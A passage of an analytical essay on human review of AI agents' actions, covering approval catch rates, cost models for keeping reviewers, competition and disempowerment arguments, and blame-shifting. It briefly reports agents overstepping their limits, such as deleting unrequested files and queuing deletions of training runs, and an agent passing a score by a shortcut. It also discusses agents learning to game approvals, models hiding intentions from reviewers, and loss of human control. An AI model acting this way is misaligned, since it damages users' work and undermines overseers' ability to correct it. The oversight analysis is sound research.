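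These reports show how approval fails but not how often, because people post about disasters and rarely about a command they sensibly refused. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports and weaknesses in the software around it to 218; the user was not the most common cause. The problem also affects agents from more than one company. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave harmless tasks to four agents, including Claude Code and Codex. In one example, three of the four destroyed a file that nobody had told them to delete.

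### The case for redesigning the human check

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi conclude that developers have designed the human's job badly, not that people should stop approving agents' actions. The user has to judge a fast stream of technical actions while also getting their own work done. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer," because using the agent wears away the skill and attention that judging requires.

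They add that the damage can spread to the AI. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work and train on it, tired users will teach the agent to produce whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Salerno and colleagues make a related point about systems that learn a user's preferences from past decisions, since a user may have clicked "allow" a hundred times out of habit or to meet a deadline.

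Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose many remedies. Users could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review a finished batch of related changes instead of each command. Employers could plant known errors, enforce breaks, rotate staff, and make sure that the reviewer isn't the person who benefits from a quick approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi expect the objection that people will simply adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page to read, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen.

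The evidence supports some of these remedies better than others. Breaks and rotation address the decline over a session, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even at the start. If that figure is roughly right, a reviewer who never tired would still miss most of them.

Clearer approval requests look more promising. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each request described the action in plain language. Participants who were asked to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

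That is far better than 13.6%, but the plain language may not be the reason. Seven of the 18 actions were out of bounds, so people had reason to keep looking and few actions to review. Some of the seven were also things a user might welcome, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved.

Asking people less often didn't help. In a second group, a model handled eight actions by itself and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. People blocked those seven 53.9% of the time. If the model had blocked all ten itself, it would have stopped those seven, but also three of the eleven actions that the task required.

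A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized. The result still suggests that people who write rules may put off the decision.

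There is a good argument for batch review but little direct evidence. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and undo it. The system interrupts the user during the work only about sensitive files, because a password leak can't be undone. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the user could still have rejected the changes at the end, but this doesn't show that users would do so.

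A fairer test of the redesigns would repeat Anthropic's experiment with several groups of people. One group would see the ordinary requests, another would see plain descriptions of each command's effects, and a third would review batches of changes. All would face the same dangerous commands as the automatic reviewer, and the researchers would count how many harmless actions each group blocked. If people using one of the redesigned checks caught many of the commands the automatic reviewer missed, that would be a strong case for keeping a person in that role.

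### Research inside AI companies

AI companies use the same tools for their own work. By April 2026, most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by text processed, ran under Auto-review. Auto mode is the default for all of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code. Anthropic found that interventions by its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. OpenAI's researchers also still step in on many of the longer tasks. But people now step in mainly to help the agent, and software handles most permission requests.

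Some of those permissions protect the research. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of chips. The automatic reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

People now tend to check the finished work and a few sensitive actions. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed customers whom Anthropic had chosen to feature. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes when he returned. He still reads what Claude writes about colleagues' code before it goes out. An engineer at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, chooses to check every action by hand when Claude is working on live systems, because "you're still responsible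 for what happens".

Nuro's overnight agents work on problems with a measurable score, so an agent can tell by itself whether it is improving. Data & Society saw how a score can mislead when it watched a biology laboratory test agents on similar tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had got its result.

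The lead researcher had a quick check for another task, tracking the flies' legs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both and looked for that pattern. But if an agent moves data between two programming languages that number rows differently, every label can shift by one video frame while the plot still looks right. An automatic permission reviewer would stop neither error, because neither involves a dangerous command.

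## Theories of why human checks are removed, kept and assumed

Even a poor human check is worthwhile if it prevents enough harm. Anthropic's testers caught so few of the dangerous commands its automatic reviewer missed that adding a human check looks almost worthless, but a short calculation shows how much harm the check would have to prevent to be worthwhile. The same calculation shows why companies have more reason to drop human checks as machines get faster and better.

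### When a human check pays for itself

Suppose an automatic reviewer looks at everything an agent does, and a company is deciding whether a person should look as well. Let *p* be the share of the agent's actions that are harmful, *a* the share of harmful actions that the automatic reviewer catches, and *h* the share of the remaining harmful actions that the person catches. *L* is the average loss when a harmful action goes through, and *c* is the cost of one human review, including any delay. The person prevents a loss only if an action is harmful, the machine misses it and the person notices. The human check therefore pays if

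*p*(1 − *a*)*hL* > *c*

In Anthropic's study, *a* was 0.89 and *h* was 6 out of 116, or about 5%, so (1 − *a*)*h* is about 0.0057. The person therefore prevents about 6 in every 1,000 harmful actions, and the check pays only if *L* is more than about 176*c*/*p*. If a review takes 30 seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour, *c* is 50 cents.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Loss at which review pays, person alone | Loss at which review pays, person behind the automatic reviewer |
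|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $370 | $8,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3,700 | $88,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $37,000 | $880,000 |

The automatic reviewer raises the threshold about 24-fold, mostly because it leaves only a ninth as many harmful actions for people to catch. People also catch a smaller share of those actions, 5% compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. The 5% is based on only six catches, so the true value of *h* could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 10.8%, which would put the $88,000 figure between about $42,000 and $190,000. Real users probably catch more than paid testers did, which would lower the threshold.

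Speed matters because delay raises *c*, the cost of a review. If an agent whose work is worth $30 an hour waits ten minutes for someone to come back from a meeting, the review costs $5 more and the threshold rises 11-fold. On a stock exchange after Regulation NMS, a delay of a few seconds could lose the whole trade.

Better automation also raises the threshold, by about 11-fold if *a* goes from 89% to 99%, even if the person gets no worse at the job. Better agents may also do less harm, which lowers *p* and raises the threshold further. But people trust better agents with more, so *L* may grow. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm whose safeguards lag behind its AI. In the model, more capable systems get more authority, security costs rise faster than productivity, and the firm can profitably use less AI than before.

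Volume doesn't appear in the formula, because ten times as many actions bring ten times the cost of review and ten times the benefit. It still matters because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, the capacity to review doesn't automatically grow with agents' output. An employer can hire more reviewers, who may be scarce and expensive, or give each action less time, which lowers *h*. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a long session. If *h* fell in the same proportion, the threshold would more than triple.

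A more careful check helps only if it raises *h* proportionally more than *c*. A five-minute review that caught half of what the machine missed would cost $5, and would be worthwhile at almost the same loss as the 30-second review that catches 5%. Reviewers who skim are also weighing costs against benefits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends making evidence easier for reviewers to get, instead of telling them to be more careful.

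### When one action could be catastrophic

The losses that matter most can be hard to see in an average. If one action in 100 million did $10 billion of damage, a human review at Anthropic's rates would save an expected 57 cents per action, slightly more than it costs, even before counting ordinary harms. This is true even though the reviewer misses 19 out of 20 of the harmful actions that get past the machine.

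The 5% catch rate probably wouldn't hold. At 30 seconds each, 100 million reviews would take more than 400 working years, so nearly every reviewer would retire without seeing a catastrophic action. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, each encountered a dangerous command within a single session. If the catastrophe came from a model that was hiding its intentions, *h* might be close to zero.

The company's loss may also be much smaller than everyone else's. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so the same review saves it less than 6 cents. It would therefore drop the check, even though society would gain from keeping it.

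Reviewing fewer actions would help with both problems. If a rule could flag one action in 1,000, and the flagged actions included every catastrophic one, each review would save an expected $570, enough to pay for hours of an expert's time. It would save the $1 billion company $57, so the company would want the check as well. This is a good argument for human checkpoints at irreversible actions, but it depends on whether someone can list the dangerous kinds of action in advance.

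### How much to send to a person

The break-even rule is all or nothing, because if one review is worth its cost, so is every similar review. But a company might do better to review only some actions, because unreviewed errors can build on one another and because reviewers get tired.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how errors build up. Let *s* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *r* the cost of a review, and *H* the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The cost per action is then

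*T*(*s*) = *r*(1 − *s*) + *Hs*(1 + *βs*)

where *β* measures how much worse errors become when later actions rest on earlier unreviewed ones. If *β* is zero, the company should review everything when *H* is more than *r*, and nothing otherwise. If *β* is positive and *H* is less than *r*, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (*r* − *H*)/(2*βH*), up to a maximum of 1. With *H* at 0.3*r* and *β* at 1.5, that is 0.7/0.9, or 78%, so people should review about a fifth of the actions. The formula assumes that a review prevents all the harm, which is generous to reviewers, and the equation is conceptual, not fitted to data.

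In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

If a system sends this reviewer 25 actions, 10 of them dangerous, the reviewer catches all 10. If it sends 125 actions with 15 dangerous ones spread evenly among them, the reviewer's average reliability falls to about 49%. The reviewer is then expected to catch only about seven, fewer than before even though there were more to catch.

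Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to be difficult, with risk scores from a language model.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the system sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part, and the result follows largely from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. The curve also starts at 100%, whereas Anthropic's testers started at about 17%. He thought a person should approve or block two-thirds of the actions in his study, a far higher proportion than in ordinary use. The direction of the result is plausible, but the percentages aren't a sound basis for choosing settings.

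His attempt to label the actions also exposes a weakness in the break-even formula, which treats "harmful" as a plain fact. He had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Two companies could therefore agree about everything an agent did and still disagree about *p*.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several agents that can ask the same person for missing information. It recommends weighing each question against the attention it uses, which amounts to including in *c* the value of the other questions the person could have answered. It also recommends that agents keep working while they wait and withdraw any questions they manage to resolve. In the model, the option to withdraw questions makes agents ask more often but lowers the total cost, so fewer interruptions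 don't prove that a company is using its reviewers' attention better.

### The competition argument

So far, companies have been free to keep human checks that are profitable. Several writers on AI risk argue that competition will end that freedom.

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, expects machines to become very good at pursuing goals people can measure, such as higher profit or less reported crime, and people's own reasoning to count for less and less. Some countries may "put on the brakes", but they will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, only automated safeguards can keep up with them, and those may go wrong in the same ways. Leaders would keep their formal authority but might one day find that nobody carries out their orders. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano added that people who had delegated work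 to something like 100 billion AI workers would eventually be unable to reverse the delegation, because almost everyone doing anything, including the AI workers, would oppose this.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how a company might remove a single human check on an AI. At first, people examine the AI's output carefully. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, the company removes the oversight to save money. It then gives the AI vaguer goals and more authority, and rivals that refuse to do the same lose business. Hendrycks compares this to natural selection because AI systems vary, developers copy features from one version to the next, and some versions spread more than others.

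This is a realistic account of how managers decide, but deciding this way can mislead them. Suppose 20 harmful actions get past the automatic reviewer in a year. A human reviewer who catches 5% of such actions has about a 35% chance of catching none. The manager sees a year without corrections and may conclude that the agents are safe, even though the human reviewer missed all 20 harmful actions. Some of the harm, such as a deleted database, would show up anyway, but a subtly wrong analysis might not.

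*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose to firms that don't, partly because a company can copy an AI worker immediately but needs years to train a person. Once firms expect to automate a job, they also stop training people for it, so *h* may fall before the machine is ready. The firms that profit can then use their money to influence the rules meant to restrain them.

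Their most original point is that human participation is a kind of check. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. No one is in charge of preserving this dependence, because it wasn't designed as a safeguard.

The stock exchange history supports the competition argument fairly well. The people on the floor were doing some good, but customers went to faster markets anyway. Airlines also compete hard, but they still fly with two pilots because the rule applies to all of them. Competition seems to remove a human check when each firm is free to drop it and customers can't see the extra risk. The argument is much weaker where a regulator can bind every rival. Christiano's version is the hardest to answer because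 no regulator can bind every country.

### The case that people will stay in control

The best-known reply is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories got little benefit from electric power for nearly 40 years, until owners rebuilt them around production lines.

One reason they expect people to keep control is that companies adopt AI slowly where mistakes are serious. They had looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. This caution is sensible because failures can be hard to see in testing. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was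 whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

Regulation and liability can also end a race to cut safety. Narayanan and Kapoor point to steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, where companies competed by taking risks until the law made them bear the costs. In the break-even formula, liability raises the company's *L* towards society's. Narayanan and Kapoor also think careless firms often lose in the market. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

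In a related argument, *Who Can Say No?* (2026) claims that a hospital or a bank can use AI in real decisions only as fast as it can defend those decisions afterwards, so it should prefer a supplier that can show who checked the system and who could have stopped it. The paper says that this depends on buyers, insurers and owners asking for this evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a person has to approve every action, the person usually becomes a rubber stamp or the system loses out to a less safe one. They expect control to come instead from audits, monitoring, strict limits on what an AI can reach, automatic stops and actions that people can undo, and they predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. Both camps therefore expect approval of individual actions to disappear, but they disagree about whether people will still be in charge afterwards.

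The case for slow adoption is strongest for hospitals and courts and weakest for software, where Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default in August. AI companies are also among the fastest to adopt their own agents, and a failure of oversight might matter most in their research. The self-driving example has limits too, because a crash on a public road is visible and a regulator can withdraw a licence, while an agent's mistake inside a company may never become public.

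Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) separates its economic argument from its safety argument, so a reader can accept one without the other. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but disputes the claim that people can control it without a technical breakthrough. The break-in at OpenAI in July counts against the claim that control isn't particularly hard, although people did then shut the system down.

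Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI, where competition between countries is fiercest, out of their argument. The argument also doesn't cover attackers, who don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, as they acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). A hospital's caution therefore doesn't slow down someone attacking it with an unsupervised agent.

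Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, as if societies would slide into disaster without strikes, protests or political conflict. The history of airliner crews partly supports him. Union pressure kept a third person in United's 737s for more than a decade, although that position was eventually eliminated. Resistance makes the timing, and perhaps the outcome, much less predictable than the competition argument implies, but it does not show that human checks will survive.

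### A person to take the blame

A company may also keep a person who prevents almost nothing. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator becomes a *moral crumple zone*, protecting the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

One of her cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the gauge they used instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a filter whose blockage set off the accident. Early headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission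 described wider problems, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. In the formula, the operators' *h* was low largely because the designers had not given them a direct indicator of the water level.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver's job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, but people are bad at staying alert through long, uneventful stretches. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible criminal charges.

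Blame can change the break-even calculation. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the average loss is $10,000. At Anthropic's rates, a human review costs 50 cents per action and prevents about 6 cents of loss. About $1.04 of expected loss per action still gets past both checks. If having a person there let the company escape half of that loss, it would save another 52 cents, enough to justify keeping the person. But it would have little reason to pay for better information or more time, because the person would be valuable mostly for being there when something went wrong.

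The figure of one half is invented, and an employer usually remains liable for its employees' mistakes, so shifting the blame may affect reputation more than money. The shift could be more substantial when the person is a customer who clicked "approve". Elish's cases don't show that anyone planned to shift the blame, and she says it can happen by accident.

Laws that require oversight can produce the same result. An article from the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology argues that a regulator who demands a task people can't reliably perform in effect requires them to breach their duty. Overseers are blamed for ignoring the data if they overrule the AI before a tragedy, and they are also blamed if they follow the AI and it discriminates. Article 14 carries that risk unless someone shows that the overseers it requires can do the job.

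### Why planners assume a person will be there

None of these theories explains why people who write oversight plans so often start by including a human. There are at least five possible reasons, and they predict different plans.

| Explanation | What plans should look like if it is right |
|---|---|
| People are the source of the values the AI serves | People set aims and principles, with no end date, however capable AI becomes |
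| Accountability needs a person | A named person signs for important decisions, even where software does the checking |
| Today's workflow is the easiest to imagine | The human role resembles an existing job and changes only after the tools do |
| The plan is meant only for a transition | The plan states what would end the human role |
| Keeping people reassures the public | Public statements stress the role, but nobody measures how well it works |

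The explanation from values best fits Jain and colleagues' case for continuing to consult people, and it also fits the Model Spec's rule against acting on predicted decisions. Kulveit and colleagues give a political version, in which institutions serve people because people take part in them. But the explanation from values can't account for asking a developer to approve a shell command, which has very little to do with human values.

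The theory that humans are kept in the loop for accountability fits laws and regulated industries. Brokers let software block bad orders, but a chief executive must certify the controls every year. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly proposes that automated monitoring choose the cases and a named person decide them. The theory fits less well with OpenAI's 2023 plan or the debate experiments, which focus on reaching the right verdict and hardly address who would be accountable for a wrong one.

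Familiarity probably explains why early coding agents asked programmers to approve their changes. Programmers were already used to approving one another's. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Jon Udell's advice to treat the loop as "our loop", in which "we work the same way we always have" and recruit agents to join. Stefano Soatto, an Amazon executive and computer scientist, told Axios in 2025 that "we're accustomed to trusting humans". Carty and Baker made the same kind of mistake about telephone operators. But planners can evidently imagine less familiar arrangements, since debate between two AI systems resembles no existing job and recent plans have dropped the approval of every action.

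The transition explanation has the clearest support in the texts. OpenAI's 2023 plan relied on people mainly for the first automated researcher, and Anthropic's constitution describes its priority on oversight as provisional. Even Narayanan and Kapoor say that their framework may eventually need revising, at a point too distant to plan for. None of these texts includes a test for when the transition is over. Without one, a temporary arrangement could last indefinitely, or a company could end it whenever the check became inconvenient.

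People may keep human checks because the checks are reassuring, a motive that is easy to suspect but hard to prove. Elish said in 2016, in a summary on the University of Miami School of Law's website, that the phrase "human in the loop" assures people that human judgement can always overrule the machine. Haldar, in *Beyond Human in the Loop*, complains that almost every conversation about AI agents ends up at "the same reassuring phrase". The shortage of measured catch rates fits this explanation, but it would also fit neglect. The best evidence against it is that Anthropic measured its human check, published an embarrassing result and changed the default. A company that kept the check mainly for show would have had reason not to measure it, although Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the change.

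A plan may include a human check for more than one reason. To separate these reasons, researchers could show planners that a human check catches only 5% of what the machine misses, and ask what they would change. Someone concerned with values would move the person to a different decision, and someone concerned with accountability would keep the person's signature. A planner who had copied a familiar workflow should be willing to redesign it, and one who saw the check as temporary might end it sooner. A planner who wanted reassurance would keep the check and prefer that the figure stay unpublished.
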